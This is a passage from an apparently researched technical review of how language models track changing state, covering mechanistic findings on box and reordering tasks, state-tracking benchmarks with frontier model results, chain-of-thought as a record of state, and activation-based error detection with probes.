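So the activation at the box number correctly encodes which object left which box, and the model does not use it. What the model uses is a mark on the object's name. This mark can't depend on the box that the instruction names, because a transformer of this kind reads from left to right and has not reached the box number yet. It amounts to "the ring is gone", where the action model has "the ring is no longer in Box 2". (A passage with the order reversed, such as "from Box 2, remove the ring", would be an interesting test, because the box number would then be available at the object's name.)

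When an object is put in a box, by contrast, the effective mark is mainly at the box number. A move combines a "gone" mark on the object with a "here" mark at its new box.

The usual boxes task does not reveal the "gone" mark. Each object occurs only once, and the instructions only remove objects from boxes that contain them. A removed object is therefore no longer in any box, so a model that suppresses it everywhere gives the right answer.

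### Three predicted failures

Tang and colleagues used this account to predict mistakes that nobody had tested for. They wrote 300 passages for each of three situations in which suppressing an object everywhere is wrong.

| Situation | Shortened example | Question | Correct answer | Answer if the mark applies everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | hat | anything but the hat |
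| Two objects with the same name | A pill is in Box 0. A jar and a pill are in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | jar and pill | jar |
| Putting an object back | The apple is in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 | apple and peach | apple |

The next table shows how often each model left out the object, as predicted, and how often it named the object when the researchers erased the mark in the passages where it had failed.

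| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: failed | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failed | Llama-3.1-70B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two objects with the same name | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Putting an object back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The passages with two pills are the best evidence because the correct answer is clear, both models often got it wrong, and erasing one mark at one layer fixed about three quarters of the mistakes. In STRIPS terms, "a pill is in Box 0" and "a pill is in Box 3" are separate atoms, and the models treated an action that deletes one as if it deleted both.

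The correct answer is less clear when an item is removed from the wrong box. The action's precondition fails, so under a strict action model the passage is invalid. Tang and colleagues count the instruction as having no effect. But a person might well assume that the writer had mixed up the box numbers and that the hat was gone, and a model trained on human text might answer accordingly. The repair worked in most of these cases too, so the mark clearly contributes to the answer.

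When a removed object returns, a model that tracks each box separately can ignore the removal, because it concerns Box 1 and the question is about Box 0. In a model that marks the object as gone everywhere, the later "put" has to override the removal. The 13B model failed in 62% of cases, but the mark may not be the main reason, because CodeLlama also has trouble when nothing has been removed. In passages with a single "put", it tended to list either the original objects or the new one, and it gave the full contents only 19% of the time. This difficulty would explain why erasing the mark helped in only 24% of cases. Tang and colleagues instead suggest that the model fails to order the two instructions.

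Llama-3.1-70B made this mistake in only about three of 300 passages (1%), too few for its 50% repair rate to mean much. To avoid the mistake, the model must either let the later "put" override the removal or apply the removal only to Box 1, and a mark on the object alone does neither. Tang and colleagues found signs of a second process, specific to the box, that was too weak in the models they examined to cancel the general suppression. This second process may be stronger in larger models.

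The researchers applied the repair only where they already knew the model had gone wrong, which also limits its practical use. If someone erased the mark after every removal, the model would list objects that really were gone, which is how the researchers had shown that the mark matters. Knowing when to erase it requires a correct record of what the boxes contain, and anyone with that record doesn't need the model's answer.

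It is unclear how well these results describe a model that does the task properly. Without worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama gave completely correct contents for only 13% of non-empty boxes after one change, so the researchers mostly analysed cases in which its first word was right. With two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B got 91% right after one change and 57% after seven. Examples can also alter the procedure a model uses. In CodeLlama, a removal also suppressed objects in neighbouring boxes, but this largely disappeared with two examples in the prompt. The general suppression of removed objects still appeared with examples, and it appeared in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models the researchers tried.

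### Two ways to track reorderings

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) reached a different result with a different task. They trained small language models to track the order of three or five items through up to 100 reorderings, giving the current order after each one. The five-item version is the S5 task.

They considered four methods that a transformer might use. It could apply the reorderings one at a time, with one layer for each. With three items, it could also find the answer in a fixed number of layers, however many reorderings there are. They found neither of these methods in the networks, which used one of the other two.

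The *associative* method multiplies actions in pairs, as described earlier. After layer l, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2ˡ actions, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions. Until the last step, most positions contain a function that would turn an earlier state into a later one, rather than a state.

The *parity-associative* method first rules out half of the possible orders. Any reordering takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, never both. By counting the odd reorderings, a network can determine whether the combined reordering is even or odd. This eliminates 60 of the 120 possible orders of five items, or three of the six orders of three items. The network then finds the right order among the rest using roughly the associative method.

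To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues changed the first action of a sequence and then restored the original activations, layer by layer, for a longer and longer part of the sequence. This measures how far information about the first action has travelled at each layer. In both the associative and the parity networks, the distance grew exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer joins blocks twice as long as the last. In the parity networks, though, information about whether the number of swaps was even or odd reached the end of the sequence within the first few layers. Consistent with this, probes of a parity network trained on three items gave the correct order a probability of one third after about two layers, as expected if the activations encode only whether the number of swaps is even. Only the parity networks had attention heads that attended almost entirely to the odd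 reorderings.

The method a network uses affects its accuracy on long sequences. Both kinds of network were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. The associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity networks did. As sequences grew, the parity networks got the exact order wrong before they got "even or odd" wrong. Li and colleagues also trained five networks on gradually longer sequences. All five mastered sequences of 25 actions, but only the two that used the associative method carried this over to sequences of 50.

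Which method a network learns depends partly on chance, since identical networks can learn different methods just because they saw the data in a different order. Earlier training can also determine the method. Pythia models that had already learned from ordinary text mostly learned the associative method, while those that started from random weights mostly learned the parity method. When Li and colleagues first trained the text-trained models to predict only even or odd, the models learned the parity method instead. Training on artificial documents in which some tokens tend to occur together pushed networks that started from random weights toward the associative method. So developers can sometimes choose how a network will track a state, at least on this task.

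### Why the two studies differ

None of the models in either study updated a state one action at a time. Li and colleagues' networks combined actions across layers, but Tang and colleagues found no sign of that in the boxes task. They suspect that the wording is the main reason. Their instructions name the object and the box, so a model can find the answer by looking for sentences about that box. A reordering such as "the first item goes to fourth place" doesn't name the item, so the network has to take account of every earlier reordering to know which item moved.

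This matches the theory, since the boxes task only overwrites facts, while reorderings of five items are at the hardest level. Kim and Schuster had already tested a version of the boxes task whose wording falls between the two, with instructions such as "move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2". Three of these moves can swap the contents of two boxes by way of an empty one, so with enough boxes this version is as hard as the S5 task. A small model they had trained on the boxes task was almost perfect on the ordinary version. When they trained it on this one, nearly all of its mistakes involved instructions that depend on the current contents. It would be worth repeating Tang and colleagues' probes on passages with these instructions. If the wording is what matters, a model that gets them right should show intermediate results that are absent when every object has a name.

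The training also differs. Li and colleagues trained their networks to give the correct state after every action, which makes it worthwhile to compute the state at every position. Predicting ordinary text seldom requires this. When a model processes a description of seven boxes, it has no information yet about which box a question will concern, or whether there will be a question, so looking things up later may take less computation. Many of Li and colleagues' networks had also started out as ordinary language models, so the difference isn't simply between pretrained and specially trained models. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use either method for situations described in natural language.

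It is unclear how far these findings apply to the frontier models of late 2026. The three models that Tang and colleagues studied most closely date from 2023 and 2024, and Li and colleagues used GPT-2 and Pythia, which are older and smaller. The drop in failures between the 13B and 70B models suggests the "gone" mark matters less as models improve, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Lookup by order markers has better support, since researchers have found it in models from 2 to 405 billion parameters. Current models can also write out intermediate steps, and Tang and colleagues suggest this helps because the model then has to rely on such marks only over short stretches of text.

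Anyone can test a current model on the two-pill passages without access to its activations. If the model leaves out the second pill, that suggests it has the same fault. If it answers correctly, we can't tell from the answer alone whether it is looking up facts more carefully or keeping a full record of the boxes.

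## How accurately do current language models track long sequences of changes?

The best models of late 2026 can follow a thousand room swaps without a mistake if they write out their reasoning, but even large models often fail at two swaps when they answer without intermediate steps. Accuracy also depends on whether later changes overwrite earlier ones, so a single score for "state tracking" is not very informative.

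### One sequence in four versions

StateBench, the benchmark that *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced in November 2026, poses each problem at all four levels of difficulty. Its generator starts with the hardest version, in which 2 to 16 variables receive starting values and then either take new values or swap with each other. It makes the easier versions by rewriting the swaps. If b is 11 and d is 59, a swap becomes:

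| Level | Assignments |
|---|---|
| Swapped | tmp ← b, b ← d, d ← tmp |
| Updated from itself | b ← b + 48, d ← d + 52 (wrapping round at 100) |
| Overwritten | b ← 59, d ← 11 |
| Written once | b ← 11, d ← 59 |

(The last three rows leave out the temporary variable.) At the easiest level, every assignment repeats the starting value, so nothing changes. All four versions have the same variables and assignment positions, so a difference in accuracy should come from the kind of update.

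Problems have between 8 and 64,000 assignments, and the longest are almost a million tokens long. Each has one correct and four wrong final states to choose from, so guessing scores 20%. The same problem appears in six formats, including program code, spreadsheet instructions, descriptions of people moving between rooms, and "magic numbers" scattered through an essay, as in RULER, an established test of long-context recall.

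### Networks trained on the benchmark

The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 assignments. Transformers learned the two easier levels at those lengths. Transformers without a position signal began to fail as soon as problems were longer than those in training, while those with rotary positions failed at about ten times the training length. Transformers did not fully learn swaps, even at the training lengths.

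Gated DeltaNet remained perfectly accurate on the first three levels up to 64,000 assignments, 250 times the training length. It also learned swaps at the training lengths. With the wider range of β, which allows sign changes, it stayed accurate on swaps up to about ten times those lengths, but with the narrower range it failed as soon as sequences were longer than those in training. Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers behaved much like Gated DeltaNet alone.

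The trained models did worse than the theory allows on some problems and better than it suggests on others. In principle, a transformer can solve every "written once" problem at any length, and Gated DeltaNet with the wider range can track swaps indefinitely, but the trained models did neither. The narrower range was enough for values that update themselves, even though some of these problems contain chains of more than 21,000 dependent updates. The rounding construction described earlier shows one way this could work.

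### Pretrained and frontier models

Ordinary pretraining gave worse results than training on the task. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, the transformer Olmo-3 and a hybrid version of it, did well on values written once, got about 90% right on overwritten values, and were at chance on swaps at every length. These results use each model's best score over the six formats.

Using each model's best format makes these models look better than they are, because their accuracy depended heavily on format. Some small models were nearly perfect on "written once" problems in the RULER format but close to chance when the same problems appeared as spreadsheet instructions. Testing a model in only one format could therefore suggest either that it tracks state well or that it can't do so at all.

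The researchers also asked four frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) to write out the final state instead of choosing among five. All four did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder ones, their accuracy fell to chance, which is close to zero for a written answer, once the problems reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper does not report how much reasoning it allowed the models, which matters for interpreting these results.

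### A thousand room swaps

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, used a simpler task. Each document assigns five people to five rooms, lists 100, 300 or 1,000 swaps between two people, and asks where everyone is. This is the S5 task with one swap per step. Lee wrote five documents of each length, in Korean, and counted an answer only if all five people were in the right rooms. Ten models attempted the longest documents by reasoning alone:

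| 1,000-swap documents solved | Models |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 4 of 5 | GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 |
| 1 of 5 | Grok 4.7 |
| 0 of 5 | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B |

Five documents are too few to rank the leading models. A model that solves only 55% of such documents would still have a one-in-twenty chance of solving all five. In one of the five, everyone ends up back where they started, so a model could get it right by ignoring the swaps. But the successes are still impressive. If a model's errors are independent, it can make no more than about one error per 9,500 steps to solve 90% of 1,000-swap documents.

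The reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the document's length, as one would expect if the models worked through the swaps in order. Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. GPT-6.1 Sol used 2,389, 8,169 and 15,534. Nemotron reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on every 1,000-swap document without giving an answer, while Qwen returned the starting rooms.

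In a related test with arbitrary reorderings of five items, Lee compared answers with and without written steps. When Qwen3.8-27B had to answer immediately, it got 3 of 100 two-step sequences right. Its usual mistake was to give the latest reordering as the final order. When it wrote out its steps, it got 96 of 100. With written steps, it also made no mistakes on sequences of 8, 16 or 32 reorderings, using 230 to 250 tokens for each, but solved only one of four sequences of 256.

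*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Jev, a model that makes decisions in a single pass. Jev found every update in logs of up to 20,000 tokens. But its accuracy dropped when an answer depended on two updates, and was between 53% and 80% when it depended on 16. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 gave an earlier state of the correct user. This suggests that a model can find every change and still fail to combine them.

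### Combining the changes outside the model

Lee, who works at the company Attractor Dynamics, also tested a way to avoid this problem. The language model reads 50 lines at a time and lists only who swapped with whom. A small external program, the *register*, stores the current order as one of 120 possibilities and looks up the next order in a table. Seven models tried the five 1,000-swap documents both with and without the register. All seven solved every document with it, including four that had solved none without it. For Sonnet 5.5, the register cut the median time from 136 to 10 seconds and the average cost from 33 to 15 cents.

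A simple parser that picked out the two names in each line by pattern matching also solved all 15 when combined with the register, so these documents don't need a language model. The parser took about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 swaps. The method would be more useful for changes described in free text, but the evidence there is weaker. On comments from software issue trackers, a 4-billion-parameter reader trained for the purpose identified the recorded value 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for a baseline based on how often values occurred. On questions about long conversations, GPT-6.1 Terra did worse with the register (86.0%) than without it (94.7%).

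The register can't recover from a misreading either. In another experiment, Lee used a small trained classifier to read events directly from the activations of a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The classifier read all 43,687 events correctly in each of 299 sequences. On a fresh machine with 299 new sequences, it made a single mistake, at event 278 of one sequence. The register was wrong at that position and every later one in the sequence, 43,410 in total.

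This is because applying the same reordering to two different orders of five items leaves them different, so reading later events correctly can never repair an earlier mistake. In the door world, by contrast, the next open-door event would correct the door's recorded position regardless of earlier mistakes. A missed event therefore does far more damage in a log of reorderings than in a log of overwritten values.

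### Why the two tests disagree

StateBench suggests that frontier models lose track of swaps within tens of thousands of tokens. The room-swap test suggests that the best of them can follow a thousand swaps. The tasks differ in several ways:

| | StateBench (frontier models) | Room swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Length | failure between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens | up to 1,000 swaps |
| Items to track | 2 to 16 variables | 5 people |
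| How a swap appears | three assignments through a temporary variable | one sentence |
| Other text | filler in between | none |
| Reasoning | not reported | high effort for GPT models, adaptive thinking for Claude |

The lengths are given in different units, but they overlap more than they appear to. Judging by the benchmark's overall statistics, an assignment takes about 15 to 25 tokens, so 10,000 to 64,000 tokens would contain a few hundred to a few thousand assignments.

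To see how much the reasoning settings matter, Lee ran some of the same models on 30 StateBench problems of each type, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens:

| Model and problems | Correct | Cut off by the limit | Correct among those finished | Correct with register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, updated from itself, 32,000 tokens | 17 | 13 | 17 of 17 | 29 |
| Opus 5.5, swapped, 32,000 tokens | 4 | 24 | 3 of 6 | 30 |
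| GPT-6 Sol, updated from itself, 32,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swapped, 32,000 tokens | 0 | 4 | 0 of 26 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, updated from itself, 16,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, swapped, 16,000 tokens | 2 | 0 | 2 of 30 | 29 |

One of Opus's replies had already given the right answer when it hit the token limit. Most of Opus's failures were replies that hit this limit. It had used a median of about 24,900 reasoning tokens on the 1,000-swap documents, so the same limit would probably have cut it off on those too. The two GPT-6 models usually finished but still gave wrong answers. Even with four times the token limit and high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Sol solved only 4 of the 30 self-updating problems and 1 of the 30 with swaps. When it could write and run a program, it solved 25 and 27.

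The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. GPT-6 Luna failed both tests. Opus 5.5 passed one and mostly ran out of space in the other, though it solved only half of the few swap problems it finished. GPT-6 Sol did not take the room-swap test, so its failures are not evidence about the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which passed.

A third test suggests that space isn't the only obstacle. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models logs of 2,048 operations that rotate the contents of two, three or four of 16 slots. The models had to ignore operations marked as aborted or as belonging to a test environment, then give the final contents of one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all 40 logs and got 9 right. Claude Opus 4.8 got 18 right and ran out of space on 9, despite a limit of 128,000 tokens. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when they were given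 the final contents of the slots, so the difficulty was in working out the contents rather than reading them.

All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named something that had been in the slot earlier. Guo and colleagues also ran a small follow-up on four logs that GPT-5.6 Sol had previously failed. The model solved all four when they added a correct list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations, and also when they removed the irrelevant operations but kept the entire chain that determined the answer. Four logs are weak evidence, but the results suggest that deciding which operations matter may be harder for the model than following them.

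### Preconditions and indirect effects

In the tests described so far, every change is allowed and its effect is explicit. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether models can identify which actions are possible and what indirect effects an action has. It covers eight planning domains and sequences of up to 19 actions. After one action, GPT-4o correctly answered 88% of open questions about an object's properties, but only 27% of those about which actions were possible or which action in a sequence was the first to fail. After 19 actions, the figures were 67% and 42%. Applying effects was evidently easier for GPT-4o than checking preconditions.

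To test indirect effects, Handa and colleagues added derived facts to the domains. For example, a block is clear if nothing is on it, and stable if it is clear and on the table. GPT-4o answered none of the open questions about such facts correctly, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 18.4% correctly. The published error margins imply that this was 7 of only 38 questions, so the percentage is imprecise. GPT-4o often left out the derived facts altogether, even though the prompt described them. The researchers suspect that it was recalling the original versions of these well-known domains, which don't contain them.

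Writing out the state helped, but only for models that could make single updates reliably. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) had a model produce the complete state after each action in a separate call and check the preconditions before the next action. On ActionReasoningBench's questions about the whole state, DeepSeek-v3's accuracy rose from 80% to 100% in one domain and from 76% to 100% in another. GPT-4o's rose from 74% to 95% in a third domain but fell from 80% to 53% in a fourth. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did worse with this method on all four types of question in one domain. Wu and Liu connect the remaining errors to the frame, ramification and qualification problems.

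These models are now old, and newer ones do much better on planning, which requires valid actions at every step. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of problems in four datasets from PlanBench, a standard benchmark on which language models used to fail. But PlanBench is easy by the standards of planning programs. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) points out that its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. The paper's own problems have up to 477 blocks, and some need more than 1,000 steps.

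Corrêa and colleagues tested 360 of these harder problems from eight domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid plans for 245, and the best of three conventional planners found them for 234. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231. GPT-3.5 had solved none even with the normal names. A separate program checked each plan, so every precondition held in the plans counted as valid. One plan from GPT-5 had 1,729 steps.

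Models can write valid plans of this length yet lose track of variables, partly because planning actions with named objects only overwrite facts, and frontier models are good at that level. A model writing a plan can also choose actions that keep the state simple, which a model following someone else's log can't do. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini often put every block on the table before building anything, which makes the state very easy to track.

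*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) removes some of this freedom by testing models on everything a system could do. In its Petri nets, an action consumes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others, and is possible only if there are enough tokens to consume. Models must work out, for example, how many different states the system can reach within a given number of steps, or whether it can get stuck. Guessing scores about 25%.

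| Model and reasoning effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 82.7 | 52.5 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 96.4 | 90.9 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 84.3 | 70.0 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 92.7 | 83.8 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 96.8 | 74.5 | 41.3 |

With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from little better than guessing on the hard problems to the best score of any model tested. Benchmark results for reasoning models, including those on StateBench, therefore need to be reported with the effort setting.

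### Are the written steps a record of the state?

If a model writes down where everyone is after each swap, people can apparently read its state from the text without a probe. But the text is a reliable record only if the model's next step depends on it.

A small transformer trained to write the state after every update used the last state it had written as its memory. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* tested three tasks with 60 possible states each. When the researchers replaced the latest written state with a false one, the network's accuracy on the next state fell to 1.7%. False entries further back made almost no difference. In the last layer, the researchers could match 90% of the feed-forward neurons to a particular next state.

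Training on texts with such errors raised accuracy after a false entry from 1.7% to 89.6%. Probes suggest that the network had learned to retrieve the true previous state from its activations. This makes the network more robust, but it makes the text a less reliable record of the states it uses, since it can now write one state and continue from another. A version trained on texts with missing steps also encoded the two states after the one it was about to write, so it could compute some steps without writing them down.

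Writing out every state did not make the network reliable on longer sequences either. After training on sequences of up to 20 updates, it got 87% of sequences with 22 updates right, 24% of those with 24, and none of those with 30. Even with the last state written down, the network has to find the right update in a longer list.

For larger models the evidence is less direct. Qwen3.8-27B could hardly combine two reorderings without written steps, so its correct answers on longer sequences must have depended on those steps. But on 25 sequences of 64 reorderings, it gave the right final order in 24 and a completely correct series of steps in only 23, so at least one right answer followed a mistake in the steps.

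When models write out each step, people can often find where they go wrong. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) records the first incorrect step in each attempt by five models on three kinds of task. On one kind of task, a Claude model retained about 98.7% of its accuracy with each additional step and solved 55% of 50-step problems. On the hardest kind, 1,953 of 2,000 attempts failed, and the first error came, on average, between the third and fifth steps.

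But a model may write down only what it needs to answer the question. In the test with 16 slots, all 31 of Opus 4.8's completed answers describe tracing one slot backwards through the log. This shows where one item came from but doesn't give the contents of the other 15 slots. Six of the nine attempts that ran out of space instead began simulating all the slots from the start, which would have given a complete record. The interface returned only summaries of Opus's reasoning, so even the backward traces could not be checked in full.

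## Can errors on unfamiliar action sequences be foreseen from inside the network?

Researchers can sometimes tell from a network's activations that a particular answer is probably wrong, even when the input is unlike the training data. They have shown this mostly on short texts that describe no state changes. For action sequences, the best evidence comes from Othello, where errors are so rare that most warnings would be false alarms.

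The theory of counting programs predicts that softmax transformers will lose track of coloured balls under the loose rules, and the "gone" mark predicts that language models will leave out the second pill. Both predict that a kind of sequence will cause errors, but the networks still answered many of those problems correctly, and neither predicts which individual answers will be wrong.

### What activations can reveal about an error

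Suppose a network accepts "enter" at step 150 although the door is shut. At least three things could have happened inside it:

- The activations encode "shut", but the output depends on something else. Anyone who reads the encoded state and compares it with the output can see the conflict.
- The activations encode the door's position only faintly, as the taxi network did with its location before many of its impossible turns. A measure of how clear the signal is could then give a warning.
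- The activations clearly encode "open". The output follows from the encoded state, so nothing inside the network looks wrong, and only a separate record of the door would reveal the error.

In state tracking, models may commonly represent a wrong state clearly. Models that fail on long logs often output an earlier value, and they can represent an outdated value as clearly as a current one.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's activations must encode whether it refuses a factual question, since this depends only on the model, but need not encode whether its answer is correct, since that also depends on the world. In the paper's tests, using activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over simple features of the prompt.

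### Comparing the encoded facts with the answer

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for cases in which a model encodes the right facts but gives the wrong answer. Their passages describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a food they like. The model was Tulu-2-13B. Training a probe for every possible fact would take far too many probes, so they combined simpler ones:

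1. One probe for each category (names, countries, occupations and foods) reads the activation at every token and reports which value it contains, if any.
2. A similarity score measures how strongly each value is linked to each name, using the matching vectors that Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier.
3. Each value goes to the name with the highest score. If "Laos" scores higher with "Alice" than with "Bob", the result is the fact that Alice lives in Laos.

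To find which part of the activations carries these links, the researchers first erased the links, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one at a name and one at a country, would restore the correct answer. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough. With 50 random dimensions, the probes never got all six facts in a passage right.

The researchers fitted the probes on simple English templates and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They also made the model answer wrongly, either by beginning the prompt with "Always answer the opposite" or by fine-tuning the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages. The table shows how well the extracted facts matched the true ones, measured as the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

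| Passages | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, misleading instruction | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, misleading instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, misleading instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish, after fine-tuning on wrong answers | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The model evidently still encoded most of the facts when its answers were wrong, but it was following an instruction to answer wrongly and had not lost track of anything. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a case closer to an ordinary mistake. In controlled tests of such links, a probe often decoded the correct pairing when the model gave a wrong one.

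The probes would be unreliable as an alarm for the model's errors, even on ordinary stories. The model got all six facts right in 93% of the stories, but the probes did so in only 55%. Treating every disagreement between them as a model error would give a false alarm on at least 38% of the stories.

The probes can also share the model's errors. When a passage contradicted gender stereotypes about occupations, the model's answers and the probes both became less accurate, though the probes were much less biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias partly affects how the model links the facts in the first place. A probe that reads those links then reproduces the mistake.

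### Testing the variable behind the answer

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, developed two methods for estimating whether a language model's answer is correct, working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one of their five tasks, a sentence names two people and repeats one of the names, and the model must continue with the other. In another, the model must say whether a price lies between two limits. The other three involve recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction.

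Both methods start from a variable that the model uses on familiar inputs, such as whether the answer is the first name or the second. The researchers learn a projection P onto the part of the activation that carries this variable. They check P by swapping that part between two familiar inputs and seeing whether the answers change as expected.

*Counterfactual simulation* then takes this part from a new input and inserts it into several familiar ones:

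h′ = h_familiar + P(h_new − h_familiar)

If the activation for the new input clearly represents "second name", the model should now answer each familiar input with that input's second name. The score measures how consistently this happens. In the door world, one could take the door's part of the activation from an unfamiliar trace and insert it into familiar traces that end with the person in the hall. If the network accepted "enter" after the unfamiliar trace, it should now accept "enter" after all the familiar ones.

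*Value probing* takes less compute because it needs no extra runs of the model. A classifier is trained on familiar inputs to predict the variable's value from the activation. The score for a new input is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. The score is low when the activation lies between those the classifier has learned to associate with different values.

Huang and colleagues measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. They compared their methods with the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own answer) and with an ordinary probe, which was trained directly on examples of right and wrong answers and read the activation at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the best version of the confidence score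 for each row.

| Task | Inputs | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the other person | familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| | in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Price between two limits | familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| | with another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Multiple choice | familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| | with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

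The ordinary probe often did well on familiar inputs but could fail on unfamiliar ones. Rephrasing the sentences in the names task lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.822 to 0.444, no better than guessing. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

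### Why features the network uses should hold up better

An ordinary probe can rely on anything that separates right answers from wrong ones in the familiar examples. If a network makes most of its mistakes late in a trace, a probe could score well by reading the number of actions so far. If every new trace has 200 actions, that number would not help the probe identify which answers are wrong.

When a network uses a variable to compute its answer, that connection does not depend on which examples are chosen. A weakly represented value therefore makes a mistake more likely however the input is worded, as long as the network still computes its answer the same way. Counterfactual simulation gives some indication of whether it does. If the network computed its answer to an unfamiliar input differently, inserting the variable from that input into familiar ones should fail to reproduce the answer.

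However, Huang and colleagues found that some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. To predict errors, a variable has to belong to a step that sometimes goes wrong. The methods may also miss a value that is clearly encoded but false. If the network clearly encodes "open" for a door that is shut, inserting this value into familiar traces would make it accept "enter" every time, and the wrong answer would get a high score.

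Results on program code are mixed. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked two models whether programs were correct and tried to predict which verdicts were right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, value probing had an AUROC 0.09 higher than confidence did when the programs were in a different language from those used to fit the probe. It also beat the best method without causal features by 0.04 on average. These gains did not appear consistently for gpt-oss-20b or when the programs came from a different benchmark. One possible reason is that the variable they located was the yes-or-no verdict itself rather than a step in reaching it.

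The same researchers tried to predict whether the programs themselves were correct. On this task, the predictors carried over better between benchmarks, but largely because they detected difficult problems. They were much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. A detector for action sequences could look better than it is for the same reason. In a test that mixes short and long traces, it could get a high AUROC just by separating traces by length, which can be measured without activations. A fair test would compare right and wrong answers on traces of the same length and type.

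Activations may also add little to the information available from outside the network. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a detector from the prompt, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding activations raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on an open-ended task and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The detector was already close to perfect on the open-ended task, so it had little room to improve there.

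### Illegal moves in Othello

*From States to Dynamics* tests error detection on action sequences, using Othello-GPT. It divides illegal moves into three classes:

- placing a disc on an occupied square
- placing a disc on an empty square where it traps nothing
- making a move that only the other player could legally make

The experimenters replaced one move in each legal game with an illegal one. A linear probe on the activation at that move separated illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe, which also classified the violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate on occupied squares.

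They also tried a signal that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves, the distance the activation travels from one move to the next:

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

Here zₜ is the activation at move t. After an illegal move, these steps tend to be shorter than usual for that stage of the game. The detector compares the four steps starting at the suspect move to the four before it. Its AUROC was 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that trap nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. The experimenters then measured the steps in the features of eight types of sparse autoencoder. The best type, a gated autoencoder, raised the overall AUROC to 0.75.

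Both methods work only after the network has processed the illegal move. The supervised probe could still be useful, because an operator could run a proposed move through the network before playing it. The step-length signal needs three further moves, so its warning would come too late.

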